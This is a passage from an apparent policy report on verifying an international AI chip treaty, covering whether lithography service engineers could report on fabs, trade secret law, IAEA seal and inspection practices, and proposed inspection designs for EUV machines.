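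### What the law could do to an engineer who reports

Changing the contracts wouldn't be enough, because several chipmaking countries treat leaking chip secrets as a serious crime. The Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and four other people to up to six years, according to WOKV's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*. It also fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit T$150 million (about $5 million), and the unit chose not to appeal, according to Lee (2026), *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*. A vendor can therefore be fined for what an employee does with a customer's information. South Korea prosecuted the suppliers' staff under its Industrial Technology Protection Act.

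Some countries' trade secret laws make exceptions for people who report wrongdoing. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. An international inspectorate is neither, so the Act might not protect an engineer in Arizona who reported to the treaty body. The European Union's trade secrets directive is broader and exempts people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest, which would help an engineer at a fab in Ireland.

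A serial number is unlikely to count as a trade secret anywhere, but a machine log probably does. Each member state would need a law naming the inspectorate as a lawful recipient before engineers could safely report anything from the logs.

China would be the hardest place for engineers to report from. Its Counter-Espionage Law, widened in 2023, covers illegally providing foreigners with data related to national security and interests, a phrase broad enough to include the output of an advanced fab. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and it is unclear whether a treaty inspectorate would count as one. Foreign companies' staff have reason to take these laws seriously, since in 2025 a Beijing court sentenced an employee of the Japanese drugmaker Astellas to three and a half years in prison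 for espionage.

Two Chinese decrees from April 2026 add a risk for the vendor. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) describes them as expanding tools that China has developed since 2020.

China's Decree 835 targets foreign governments' measures that violate international law and harm China's interests, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). It provides for a "Malicious Entity List", orders that forbid companies to comply with such measures, and claims for damages, according to CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026). China's commerce ministry has since issued its first order blocking US sanctions, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*.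 A reporting duty imposed by the US or Dutch government could easily fall under the decree, but one imposed by a treaty China had signed probably wouldn't.

Decree 834 could expose ASML to Chinese penalties even under a treaty. According to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026), foreign companies risk trade restrictions, investment bans and visa suspensions if they disrupt supplies to Chinese firms, or discriminate against them and cause substantial harm. If a Chinese fab refused to admit engineers who report, and ASML stopped servicing it as the treaty required, the fab could complain that ASML had cut off its supplies. China would have to exempt treaty work from the decree, and ASML would want that exemption in writing before it sent any engineers.

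### Machine tools that lock when someone moves them

Buyers of Japanese machine tools already accept a compliance check by the vendor. These computer-controlled machines cut metal very precisely, and the best can make parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Japan and the United States restrict who may buy them, but a maker can't easily control what happens to a machine after the first sale.

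IndustryWeek's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance* (2007) reports that the president of Mazak's American arm said in December 2007 that the Japanese company had begun putting relocation detectors in every new machine. Moving a machine trips the detector, and the machine won't restart until the owner gets a new code from Mazak, according to American Machinist's report of the announcement. Mazak can ask where the machine is before it releases the code.

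The industry had the recent Mitutoyo scandal in mind. In June 2007 Japan fined the company, which makes measuring instruments, about $350,000 for breaking export controls and barred it from exporting certain products for three years. Four former executives received prison sentences, according to American Machinist's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*.

Mazak went ahead with the detectors although it expected some buyers to be reluctant. By 2024 they were common enough that the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association published a notice, *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), which tells owners to call the maker's service office before moving a machine and warns that strong vibration can also stop it. The association's guidance for dealers, *For local subsidiaries and trading firms* (2024), adds that resale or re-export needs the prior consent of Japan's trade ministry.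 It also covers owners who go bankrupt or want to scrap the machine.

Buyers probably tolerate the lock because it barely affects them until they move the machine, and because export law would restrict resale even without it. It is also standard equipment, so an honest buyer needn't feel singled out.

There is little public evidence on how often people defeat the detectors, perhaps because the detectors work or because nobody publicises the failures. Readers commenting on Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* pointed out that satellite positioning is easy to fake and often fails indoors, though others replied that some machines combine it with a motion sensor. RPX's patent application *Numerical Control Device* describes a machine that locks when its internet address shows the wrong region, but an owner could probably fake the address too.

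Makers can also cheat. Arms Control Wonk's *Japnese Bust Export Violator* (2008) reports that Japanese authorities raided Horkos in 2008 on suspicion that it had understated its machine tools' capabilities to avoid needing export licences. A relocation detector can't help if the maker deliberately sent the machine to the wrong buyer.

EUV customers may already accept more vendor control than reporting by service engineers would involve. Taipei Times (2024) reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could remotely disable its EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML and TSMC declined to comment. If the report is right, TSMC relies on machines that its supplier can switch off, and a monthly confirmation of their location would be a much smaller concession. TSMC may have had no choice, but it would have none under a treaty either.

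Relocation detectors are a weaker precedent for reporting anything beyond location. They give the machine's maker no information about a machine that stays where it is, or about what it produces. An engineer who reported wafer passes would disclose information about an honest customer's business every month.

### Doing without the vendor

A chipmaker that disliked reporting could train more of its own staff or hire another company, as many fabs already do for some servicing. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has argued that if governments made ASML stop servicing immersion machines in China, other teams would take over at once, according to 快科技's *ASML总裁急了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site. He also argued that the controls would only make China become self-sufficient faster. A second article, 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), adds that ASML would no longer know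 how its machines were running, and that the fabs would keep their new maintenance skills after the policy ended.

Fouquet was arguing against a ban that would cost ASML money, so he had a reason to make replacing its engineers sound easy. CNA reports that Chinese fabs have strong incentives to keep ASML's maintenance, parts and technical support. A reporting duty would give them less reason than a ban to replace ASML's engineers, because the fabs could keep the engineers by accepting the reports. Downtime costs fabs thousands of euros a minute. Even at €2,000 a minute, eight extra hours would cost almost €1 million, which is a lot to pay to keep a serial number private.

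But a chipmaker that was breaking the treaty would willingly pay €1 million to keep a production line secret, so the fabs that left ASML would include those that inspectors most wanted to watch.

Even a partial shift to in-house maintenance would reduce the savings. Suppose fabs did enough of their own maintenance to halve the chance that a vendor's engineer is present to see a violation. Under the earlier assumptions about noticing and reporting, the saving in inspection effort would fall from 7 per cent to under 3 if inspectors must catch a single missing machine, and from 21 per cent to 9 if they must catch the loss of ten. The best-case saving after costs would fall from about €7 million a year to about €0.5 million.

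ASML would have more to lose than the inspectorate would save. If customers withdrew 0.1 per cent of its €8.2 billion in yearly service and upgrade revenue, it would lose €8.2 million. ASML could reasonably ask for compensation, which would use up the whole saving.

### What could win chipmakers over

A treaty could put the same reporting duty on every vendor, so that a chipmaker couldn't punish ASML by ordering its next immersion machine from Nikon. The duty would also have to cover independent repair companies, or they could attract customers by not reporting. It would do little where chipmakers maintain their own machines, because reports from their own technicians would only repeat what the chipmaker had already declared to the inspectorate.

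Limiting what engineers report would remove much of chipmakers' objection about secrets. Under a treaty like the one Baker outlines, the state would already have declared each machine's model, identifier and location, so an engineer who confirmed these details would tell the inspectorate only that the declaration was true. The same would apply to confirming a declared number of wafer passes, but the engineer would need to open the machine's logs. Chipmakers would have good grounds to refuse, because the logs contain far more than that number.

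Supporters could also point out that service engineers already work in the cleanroom, while every inspector is a new outsider. This is a fair reply to worries about dust and disruption, but it is less convincing on trust, because chipmakers let these engineers in on the understanding that they keep quiet about what they see. A fab manager who knew that the engineers were also reporting on the fab might have them escorted, give them less time at the machine and share fewer files with them.

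A government that joined the treaty could order its fabs to admit the engineers, but it would struggle to make a fab request a repair that its own staff could do. Chipmakers would be less likely to refuse if they could read each routine confirmation before it was sent. The engineer would then need a separate, private way to report a violation, and chipmakers could not check what was sent that way.

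## What does the IAEA let plant operators do, and what does it refuse?

Nuclear plants have long worked under an arrangement like the one chipmakers would face. The IAEA relies heavily on plant operators but assumes they might be helping their government cheat, so it has had to decide, job by job, what it can leave to them.

### Two duties in one agreement

INFCIRC/153, the model agreement that lets states refuse individual inspectors, also gives the IAEA two duties that are in tension. Under paragraph 7, each state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material, and the IAEA must verify them using methods that include "independent measurements and observations conducted by the Agency". Under paragraph 31, the IAEA must make "full use" of the state's accounting system and avoid "unnecessary duplication" of its work.

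An inspector who repeated every measurement would be ignoring paragraph 31, and one who copied the plant's figures would be ignoring paragraph 7. The IAEA's answer is to let the operator measure everything and then to check part of it. At the end of each accounting period, the operator takes stock and calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (starting stock + additions − removals) − final stock

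Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 500, ships 480 and finds 1,017 at the end. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kilograms. In a plant that handles powder or liquid, some of this difference is normal measurement error, so the IAEA tests whether the difference is larger than error would explain.

An operator could also steal material and keep it on the books. The MUF would then look normal, and the IAEA could discover the theft only by measuring the containers itself. It measures a random sample and sets the sample size with a formula similar to Baker's. If a store holds 100 containers, a thief would need to falsify five, and the IAEA accepts a 10 per cent chance of missing all five, inspectors must measure 37, while the operator still measures all 100.

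The IAEA (2022) gives both formulas in its glossary of safeguards terms. The agency also makes its own estimate of the missing material, but that estimate uses the operator's figure for any group of items that inspectors haven't measured.

### Work that operators already do

Plant operators, not inspectors, take samples of nuclear material, according to a guide that the IAEA published in 2014 for national authorities. Inspectors request the samples and watch to check that the staff follow the agreed procedure. The plant often keeps part of each sample under an IAEA seal until the laboratory results are satisfactory.

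The IAEA is stricter about environmental samples, which are wipes from surfaces that can carry traces of past work. A stray particle could produce a false result, so IAEA teams of at least two people normally take the samples, and only one person touches the wipe. But in hot cells, which are shielded rooms where staff handle highly radioactive material by remote control, the operator's staff take and package the wipes under an inspector's direction.

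These arrangements still need an inspector on site. The IAEA reduces visits by asking some operators to send time-stamped, digitally signed declarations to a secure electronic mailbox. At fuel factories, operators normally report every day which items have arrived and which they plan to ship. They must keep those items in place for an agreed time, usually one to three working days. Inspectors may arrive at short notice, typically less than 48 or 24 hours, and compare the items with the declaration.

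The operator has to commit to a figure before it knows whether anyone will check it. Unannounced repeat checks put the same pressure on pollution auditors in Gujarat.

Unannounced visits have also replaced some continuous inspection. IAEA inspectors used to be present throughout the transfer of spent fuel into dry storage at reactor sites. If the transfer equipment broke down, they went back to the office or waited, sometimes for weeks. In the case the guide describes, the IAEA replaced this continuous presence with cameras, remote monitoring, mailbox declarations and unannounced inspections. The guide reports considerable savings but gives no figures.

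### Attaching a seal or removing it

A seal joins the movable parts of a container so that nobody can open it without breaking the seal or the container. Electronic seals log each opening and closing. The IAEA also uses about 2,000 COBRA optical seals each year. Closing one cuts some of the strands in a fibre-optic cable at random, which creates a pattern that inspectors can photograph and compare later.

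An operator could easily do the manual work. However, the IAEA allows operators to attach seals or remove them, "but not both", according to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the US.

If an inspector attaches the seal, the IAEA knows directly that the right seal went onto the right container. If the operator attaches it, an inspector can still see it in place before anyone removes it. If the operator both attaches and removes it, an inspector may never see the seal on the container. The IAEA would then have only the seal's record, which could be accurate even if the seal had spent the whole time on an empty container.

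Walford, Sonnier and colleagues (1990), in *Application or Removal of Safeguards Seals by Facility Operators*, worked out what the IAEA would need before it could let operators do either job. The authors came from Sandia and the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and they considered only shipments of nuclear material. If the operator removes the seal, the sequence is:

1. An inspector checks the contents of a shipping cask and attaches an electronic seal.
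2. The receiving plant checks that the seal is intact and removes it, and the seal records the time.
3. An inspector visits later, reads the seal's record and examines the cask.

The paper then describes how a plant could cheat. Staff bring an identical, undeclared cask into view of the IAEA's camera and pretend to remove a seal from it. Out of sight, a colleague removes the real seal from the real cask and passes it into the scene as quickly as possible. The removal time in the seal's record then matches the video, but the IAEA has lost track of the real cask.

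One defence is to connect the seal to the camera, so that the video shows the seal's identity and the time. The connection must accept only a seal that the camera can see. Another defence is for the inspector to fix a second seal to the cask solely to identify it, which the operator never needs to touch. Either way, the operator no longer has to wait for an inspector before opening the cask, but the cask must then stay under surveillance until an inspector has come and checked the seal, the cask and its contents.

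The requirements are similar when the operator attaches the seal. If an inspector has already checked the contents but the plant wants to leave the cask open for a while, it must stay under camera surveillance until staff seal it. An inspector must then confirm that they attached the seal correctly before anyone removes it at the destination.

Walford and colleagues didn't estimate how much inspection this would save. They also warned that equipment would sometimes fail by accident. A loose cable could then put an honest operator under suspicion, so they thought both the plant and the IAEA should understand and accept the consequences of a failure before starting.

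### Seals at Dukovany and Temelín

The Czech plant at Dukovany has put operator sealing into practice. Gerža, in *Cask sealing procedure applied in NPP Dukovany*, describes the procedure for spent fuel on behalf of ČEZ, the company that runs the plant:

1. The operator attaches one electronic and one optical seal to the lid of the cask.
2. The electronic seal is read before the cask leaves the reactor and again after it reaches the store.
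3. The IAEA verifies the electronic record remotely from its headquarters.
4. A special camera records the image of the optical seal, which remains available for later checking.

*Safeguards Support Provided by Dukovany NPP* (Gerža, 2014) reports that the IAEA allows the operator to attach the two seals with no inspector present. The seals work differently, so someone who learned to forge the electronic record would still have to deal with the optical pattern. Gerža credits the procedure with reducing inspections and costs, but he gives no numbers and his employer benefits from it.

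Dukovany is also an unusually easy place to try this because it is the nuclear plant closest to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, and the agency already tests equipment and trains inspectors there. If something looked wrong, an inspector could arrive the same day.

The Czech regulator, SÚJB, describes an even more generous arrangement in *Safeguards in the Czech Republic*. Electronic seals and remote monitoring allow the operator of the Dukovany fuel store to attach and detach seals without an IAEA inspector present. This conflicts with the Sandia report's "not both". Sandia may have been describing the general rule and SÚJB an exception that depends on remote monitoring. Casks also stay in the store, where inspectors can examine them again, so the IAEA can recover from a mistake.

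At ČEZ's second nuclear plant, Temelín, inspectors have attached the seals themselves. ČEZ's *International Inspectors Check Spent Nuclear Fuel Relocation at Temelín* describes them attaching the first seals in the reactor hall and more once the cask is in the store, with two on each of two lids. IAEA cameras watch the casks continuously, and inspectors return once a year to check the seals. The same company can therefore have different permissions at different plants, which suggests that the IAEA judges the procedure at each site, not just whether it trusts the company.

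### The Swedish repository

The "not both" rule would be hard to apply to Sweden's plan to bury its spent fuel deep underground. An encapsulation plant will pack the fuel into casks and send them to the repository about once a day for several decades. Someone will have to seal each cask before it leaves, and someone will have to check and remove the seal when it arrives. If operators do only one of these jobs, the IAEA will need an inspector continuously at one of the two sites.

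Doing that on 250 working days a year would take about 250 inspector-days, or nearly 2 per cent of the time the IAEA's inspectors now spend in the field, which is a lot for one routine task in one country. The Sandia report therefore proposes seals that an operator could attach, verify and remove, with the IAEA's approval. Such seals would help most in this case, but a mistake would also be hardest to correct, because inspectors can't open a canister to resolve a doubt once it is underground.

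Finch, Chernikova and colleagues report in *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal* that an IAEA expert group studied safeguards for repositories from 2011 to 2016, including cameras, seals and similar devices that could track the fuel.

The IAEA's glossary describes another way to replace an inspector at such a moment. Software compares the operator's declaration with data from the IAEA's own instruments. If they match, the software signals that the operator may take an irreversible step, such as welding a canister shut. The plant's staff do all the physical work, but the permission still comes from the IAEA and is based on data the IAEA has collected.

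### Instruments that operators own or share

Modern nuclear plants are highly automated, and the instruments inside them are expensive. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009), by specialists from Sandia and the IAEA, explains why the agency sometimes shares instruments with operators or national authorities. Sharing saves money, exposes fewer people to radiation and can provide data that the IAEA couldn't otherwise get. But an operator can more easily defeat an instrument if it knows exactly how the instrument performs and can see its data.

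The IAEA therefore treats the operator as a possible opponent from the start. Its reviewers look for ways to deceive the system. According to *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008), the reviewers always assume that the operator has its government's help and knows everything about the equipment except the passwords and secret keys. They also assume that it may have a copy to practise on and can make exact counterfeits of the casing.

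To authenticate an instrument's data, the IAEA takes several precautions:

- It puts the sensors, and any cables that carry raw data, inside enclosures that show signs of tampering.
- Electronics close to the sensor add a digital signature to the data, so that the IAEA can detect any later change.
- The IAEA seals the equipment, and the operator may open it only with an inspector present.
- IAEA staff maintain all the parts that matter for security and must approve any change to the software.
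- The IAEA can hold back the readings until the operator has made its own declaration.

The last precaution matters because every measurement has some error. If a scale shows 99.6 kilograms for a container that holds 100, an operator who saw the reading first could declare 99.6 and keep the other 0.4 for itself.

Once the data are signed, the IAEA can be less strict about who handles them. In at least one installation, they travel over the host country's network to the host country's computers. But adding protection late is expensive. At one plant, the designers had left long cables unprotected, so several hundred metres of tamper-evident conduit had to be installed after construction.

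The IAEA restricts some manual work as well as matters of judgement. Its maintenance rules don't let an operator replace a circuit board alone, because a dishonest repair could corrupt every later measurement without leaving a trace. Operators can take samples and, with the right equipment, attach seals, because the IAEA can check afterwards whether they did so honestly. Only the IAEA judges whether material is missing, however much of the work others do.

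Partners sometimes find these limits insulting. Tolk and Zendel report that they ask, "Why don't you trust us?" The IAEA withholds that trust because in many cases it would also let them alter the data. Unless its director general orders otherwise, the agency must treat a partner as "a potential adversary". It can still use data from an operator's untrusted instrument, but only to check whether the data are consistent with other evidence, or after extra measures have shown that the data are genuine.

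### Sharing the work with Euratom

The IAEA has made much larger savings by working with another inspectorate. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has its own inspectors, who for years visited the same plants as the IAEA's. Under some arrangements the two worked as a joint team, and under others IAEA inspectors watched Euratom's do the work.

Much of this was duplication, according to Thorstensen and Chitumbo in *Safeguards in the European Union*. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples in these countries, and they assume that Euratom took at least as many. About half the total would have been enough. The two organisations were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

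The IAEA and Euratom agreed on a New Partnership Approach in April 1992. Its principle was "one job, one person", with quality checks so that each organisation could still reach its own conclusion. At ordinary reactors, one inspector from either organisation could carry out the quarterly checks. The table shows the effect on the IAEA's inspection effort.

| Place | Person-days a year before | Person-days a year after | Other reasons for the change |
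|---|---|---|---|
| A uranium fuel factory in Germany | 450 | 65 | None given |
| A factory for fuel containing plutonium | About 650 | About 330 | The factory wasn't fully operating |
| Another factory for fuel containing plutonium | About 410 | 290 in 1993 | None given |
| All the Euratom countries covered | About 3,000 | About 1,200 | Two large plants had closed |

The total fell by 60 per cent, but Thorstensen and Chitumbo don't separate the effects of the new approach and the closures. Both also worked for the IAEA and were describing their own department's reform. The German factory is the clearest case, since inspection effort there fell by 86 per cent and there is no sign that it was running below capacity. Inspectors had been visiting more than the IAEA's criteria required.

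Hans Blix, who then led the IAEA, told its board in June 1992 that he would not accept anything "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks". The agency needed access to all necessary information and had to draw its own conclusions. It let Euratom's inspectors install and remove sealed cameras, for example, but the cameras carried devices that showed where they had been installed and removed. Specialists from the two organisations then reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg.

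Euratom offered the IAEA more than 30 years of experience, its own laboratories and the ability to check seals, none of which a plant's staff can offer. Its inspectors answered to a public authority, so a plant that disliked their findings couldn't hire someone else. The IAEA still kept its safeguards against mistakes and deception, because Euratom represented the same countries that the IAEA was inspecting.

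These savings would be hard to repeat with service engineers. The IAEA and Euratom saved effort because two groups of professionals had been doing the same inspections. A vendor's engineers don't currently inspect anything, so an inspectorate would have no duplicate work to remove.

### Where a vendor's engineer would fit

The IAEA's rules give no obvious role to a company that supplies or repairs a plant's equipment. The IAEA's glossary allows the agency to share instruments with a national or regional authority or with the plant's operator, but doesn't mention suppliers. None of these documents describes the IAEA using a supplier's staff to observe a customer or report on one.

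The IAEA does use other outsiders. It formally qualifies laboratories in its member states to analyse samples, and outside experts help assess the security of its equipment. A licensed shipping company may carry samples that are too radioactive for inspectors to carry back themselves. But the IAEA defines what each of these outsiders does, and none has to give evidence against a company it depends on for business.

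The IAEA's contact with suppliers is mostly about design. World Nuclear News describes guidance called Safeguards by Design, which encourages equipment providers, among others, to think about inspection before anyone builds a plant. A supplier that follows it can make an inspector's job easier without giving evidence about the plant.

A service engineer would resemble the plant's staff in the most important respect, because the customer pays the engineer's employer and decides when to let the engineer in. The host government may have less power over a foreign vendor than over an operator, though, and a government that wanted to cheat would have to win over an extra party or keep it from noticing. But the IAEA's reviewers already assume that a cheating state can find skilled experts and copy equipment, so they would probably assume that it could also bribe, pressure or deceive an engineer.

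The engineer would also lack the public mandate, laboratories and professional independence that made Euratom useful. An inspectorate that followed the IAEA's practice would therefore have to treat a vendor's engineer much as the IAEA treats an operator. It could accept physical work that it could check afterwards, but it could use an engineer's unsupported statement that a machine hadn't moved only to compare with other evidence.

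## Which tasks could service engineers take on?

An inspectorate for fabs could follow the IAEA's example and decide job by job what to leave to service engineers. This section compares four jobs, ordered from least to most trust required: filing the vendor's records, handling the inspectorate's equipment, answering inspectors' questions in private, and acting as deputy inspectors. The published proposals for AI treaties don't give any of these jobs to lithography engineers. The designs here are therefore this report's own analysis, borrowed mostly from plans for checking AI chips and data centres, and some might not work in a real fab.

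### The vendor files its records

ASML would send the inspectorate a monthly file for each fab. The file would list the model, serial number and location of every machine ASML looks after there, the jobs its engineers did, the parts they used and any relocations they planned. The inspectorate would compare this with the state's declaration and ask about any differences.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that an international body collect declarations from companies that make chipmaking tools and keep a secure registry of regulated items. Scher and Thiergart propose that firms document each transfer and storage of components along the chip supply chain. Service and parts records would extend this record-keeping to machines already in use.

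*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an auditor could check such paperwork for AI chips exported from the United States. The auditor picks some chips at random and traces each one through its licence, invoice, carrier's tracking data, air waybill and warehouse receipt. An inspectorate could do the same for a relocated scanner, because the haulier keeps its own records of what it carried and where.

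Avellar and Grunewald still rate the effectiveness of document checks as low because people can forge documents and companies can hide behind complicated ownership structures. They expect the method to work only against violators of low to moderate sophistication. A government secretly making AI chips would be well above that level.

Filing would therefore rarely let the inspectorate cancel a visit. It would mostly help inspectors use their visits better, by showing them which machines had moved or received new parts. ASML's filings would cover only its own work, so if another firm supplied the parts and labour, they would omit upgrades like those that AI Policy Bulletin's *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026) mentions at Chinese chipmakers.

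The other danger is that someone falsifies the file. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that AI companies periodically submit statements signed by, for example, five or more employees from different divisions. Employees in field service, spare parts, logistics, installation and finance could sign ASML's file, so that a false entry would need several departments to cooperate.

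Chipmakers would object that parts orders reveal how heavily a fab is being used. To address this, ASML could file only a hash of each sensitive record, a short code computed from the record's contents. Any later change to the record would produce a different hash, and if ASML adds some random characters to the record before computing the hash, nobody can work back from the hash to the record. The inspectorate would then ask to see a few records at random. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests hashes for a similar purpose, to check that the claims an AI company shows its own staff match the ones it makes elsewhere.

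Penalties for incomplete records would also help. Koopmanschap and Barten's fab controls include a rule, taken from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, that halts production at any fab the authorities can't track. Under such a rule, a chipmaker that kept its machines out of the vendor's records would have to give inspectors another way to track them.

### Engineers handle the inspectorate's equipment

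An engineer who is already at the machine could photograph its serial plate, read a seal or replace a camera's battery. The inspectorate would own the monitoring equipment and control the secret keys used to sign its data. This could replace the routine monthly visit in which an inspector confirms that each machine is the declared one and is where it should be.

Avellar and Grunewald describe a suitable procedure for data centres, which they call an auditor-directed video walkthrough. A staff member carries a camera, and an auditor watching live tells them where to go and which rack to open. The auditor also makes unpredictable requests, such as to hold up a code, to show that the video isn't a recording. The feed carries signed timestamps and location data.

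Giving the camera to an ASML engineer would make a false tour slightly harder to stage, because the chipmaker would have to win over somebody who works for another company. Location data would be less useful in a cleanroom, where satellite signals may not reach. Inspectors could instead map the building's pillars and the neighbouring machines on an earlier visit, then ask the engineer to pan across them. The fab would want to cover its screens before filming.

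Avellar and Grunewald rate these walkthroughs as medium in effectiveness and in-person visits as high. Their main worry is software that can generate convincing video in real time. They also describe an alleged fraud that needed no such software. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men connected to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers in place of equipment that was already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

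Service engineers could check that a scanner matches its serial plate. Someone could attach a newer machine's plate to an older one, though nobody is likely to build a dummy scanner the size of a bus. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers are not secure against a determined cheat. A camera might miss a swapped plate, but an engineer who services the machine would know which model it was.

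The inspectorate could protect itself against a dishonest engineer by asking for evidence that's harder to fake than a label, such as a test wafer. Each scanner has its own small pattern of positioning errors, which engineers measure when they qualify the machine and which might be enough to identify it. This is speculative, and the chipmaker would lose some production time.

### Sealing a machine that engineers keep opening

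A seal on a lithography machine's frame could reveal that the machine had been moved, and a seal on the panels that engineers open for service could reveal a secret upgrade. The panels are harder to seal because the engineer who came to repair the machine would break the seal and then attach a new one. The IAEA doesn't normally let a plant's operator do both.

The case for that rule is stronger for a scanner than for a cask of spent fuel, because an engineer may have the scanner open for hours between breaking one seal and attaching the next, and an upgrade would happen during those hours. The seal would show only that nobody had opened the scanner between the engineer's visits.

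A remote inspector could watch on live video while the engineer removed the old seal and attached the new one, so the inspectorate would see both seals on the machine. If engineers opened each of the 314 EUV machines twice a week and the inspector spent half an hour each time, the work would take 314 hours a week, or about eight full-time staff. It would take more in practice because repairs happen at night and tend to cluster. The inspectorate could probably find the staff, since monthly visits to 80 fabs would need about 74 inspectors in total.

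The chipmakers' costs are a bigger obstacle. If each opening meant waiting ten minutes for the remote inspector, at €2,000 a minute, it would cost €20,000. At an invented rate of two openings per machine per week, the delays would cost about €12.6 million a week across all 314 machines. Even one opening per machine per month would cost chipmakers about €75 million a year, while using engineers' reports saved only about €7 million a year in the best case.

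The inspectorate could instead let the engineer break and replace an electronic seal without supervision, using the seal only to log when the machine is opened. Inspectors would have reason to visit if the log showed an opening that matched no job in ASML's file. This would catch a careless upgrade, but not one the engineer helped with. A careful cheat could also loosen the sealed panel and get into the machine without opening the seal.

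Sealing the frame, or the points where it meets the floor, avoids most of this trouble. An inspector would attach the seal, and no engineer would need to touch it until the machine needed to move. Then an engineer would remove it, and an inspector would attach a new one at the destination. This arrangement fits the IAEA's rule. ASML would have to confirm that routine work never disturbs those points, and somebody would have to place the seals where they don't affect the machine's precise alignment.

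A frame seal can't detect an upgrade or extra wafers. It could also stay intact while someone removed the valuable parts. But a stripped machine can't print, so requiring an engineer to photograph the machine running would expose the theft.

Avellar and Grunewald mention another device from nuclear verification that might suit a lithography scanner. It uses cameras and laser scanners to create a virtual perimeter around an object and detect unauthorised movement. Engineers in a cleanroom would cross the perimeter all day, so the device would have to ignore people and raise an alarm only for something large. The inspectorate could install it once and wouldn't have to rely on the engineers' honesty, but the device would cost more than a seal.

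### One quarter in a fab with 20 EUV machines

Suppose a fab has 20 EUV machines, each with a frame seal that an inspector has attached. During one quarter, the chipmaker moves a machine to another of its fabs, and ASML replaces the light source in a second machine. The other 18 receive routine service. Without the vendor's help, two inspectors would spend two days at the fab each month, or 12 inspector-days over the quarter.

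If ASML only filed its records, the inspectorate would probably keep all three visits, since nobody outside ASML and the chipmaker would have seen the machines. But the inspectors would know from the records to ask about the new light source and to look for the missing machine at its new address.

If engineers also handled the inspectorate's equipment, the work could divide like this:

| Event | ASML files | The engineer does | The inspectorate does |
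|---|---|---|---|
| Routine service on 18 machines | Jobs done and parts used | Films each serial plate and frame seal in the two months without a visit | Directs the filming, then checks every seal on one visit |
| New light source in one machine | Serial and part numbers of the old and new modules, and any change in wafers per hour | Films the new module before closing the machine, and films the serial plate and seal as for the others | Compares the new speed with the declared one |
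| One machine moved | Notice before the move, packing list, route and installation date | Removes the frame seal on live video | Attaches a new seal at the destination |

Inspectors would still make two visits. Two inspectors would spend two days at the fab, and two would spend a day at the destination once the machine was working again, possibly in the next quarter. That makes six inspector-days, half the original 12, or four if the destination visit can coincide with a routine one. At 15 minutes per machine, filming would take about ten hours of an engineer's time and ten of a remote inspector's. The six inspector-days saved would be worth €18,000 at €3,000 a day, or €90,000 at €15,000.

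If ASML takes back the old light source module, an inspector could see it at ASML's depot along with modules from other fabs, without an extra trip to the fab. Avellar and Grunewald propose something similar for AI chips. Officials would pick chips by serial number and give their owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or trade office. A light source is too bulky to send to an embassy, but a short deadline to show it on camera would serve much the same purpose.

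Verification is weakest when a machine is being moved. The machine travels in pieces, and from the time the old seal is removed until a new one is fitted, the inspectorate has only ASML's packing list and the haulier's records. Engineers could seal the crates, and an inspector could remove the seals on arrival. This also fits the IAEA's rule, but it adds a trip, so it would make sense mainly if governments feared that someone wanted parts to study.

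Halving the visits would also give a cheat more time. With monthly visits, an inspector would notice within about a month if a machine disappeared the day after an inspection. With one visit at the end of each quarter, the gap would be three months if somebody faked the videos, and the chipmaker would know when to expect the inspectors. If they came on a random day in each quarter, the gap could reach nearly six months, but the chipmaker couldn't be sure of having that long. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, recommend combining imperfect tools to cover each other's weaknesses. Anyone removing a machine from this fab would have to defeat the seal, the video and ASML's file, but a single cooperative engineer might be able to help with all three.

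### Interviews and a protected channel for reporting

An engineer can also tell inspectors things that no record or photograph contains. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as two separate layers of checks on large AI projects, with the hundreds of employees on such a project in mind. They also list suppliers' staff among the people who might know about an undeclared data centre, so including lithography engineers would be a modest extension of the idea.

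Their main concern is how a potential whistleblower could talk to inspectors safely. Ordinary secure messaging doesn't protect someone who is being watched on camera or whose computer has been tampered with. They would therefore have employees visit a building that the inspectors have secured. The company would have to send relevant employees there periodically, and every visit would last the same time, so that neither a visit nor its length would reveal a whistleblower.

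Several other provisions deal with the risk that people say too much or make things up:

- Both sides agree in advance what inspectors may ask. The company can question its employees afterwards to learn whether inspectors pressed them for trade secrets.
- An employee checks the company's declarations about their own work, or describes the work so that inspectors can compare it with the declarations.
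- Whistleblowers receive a reward only if inspectors can confirm the allegation independently.

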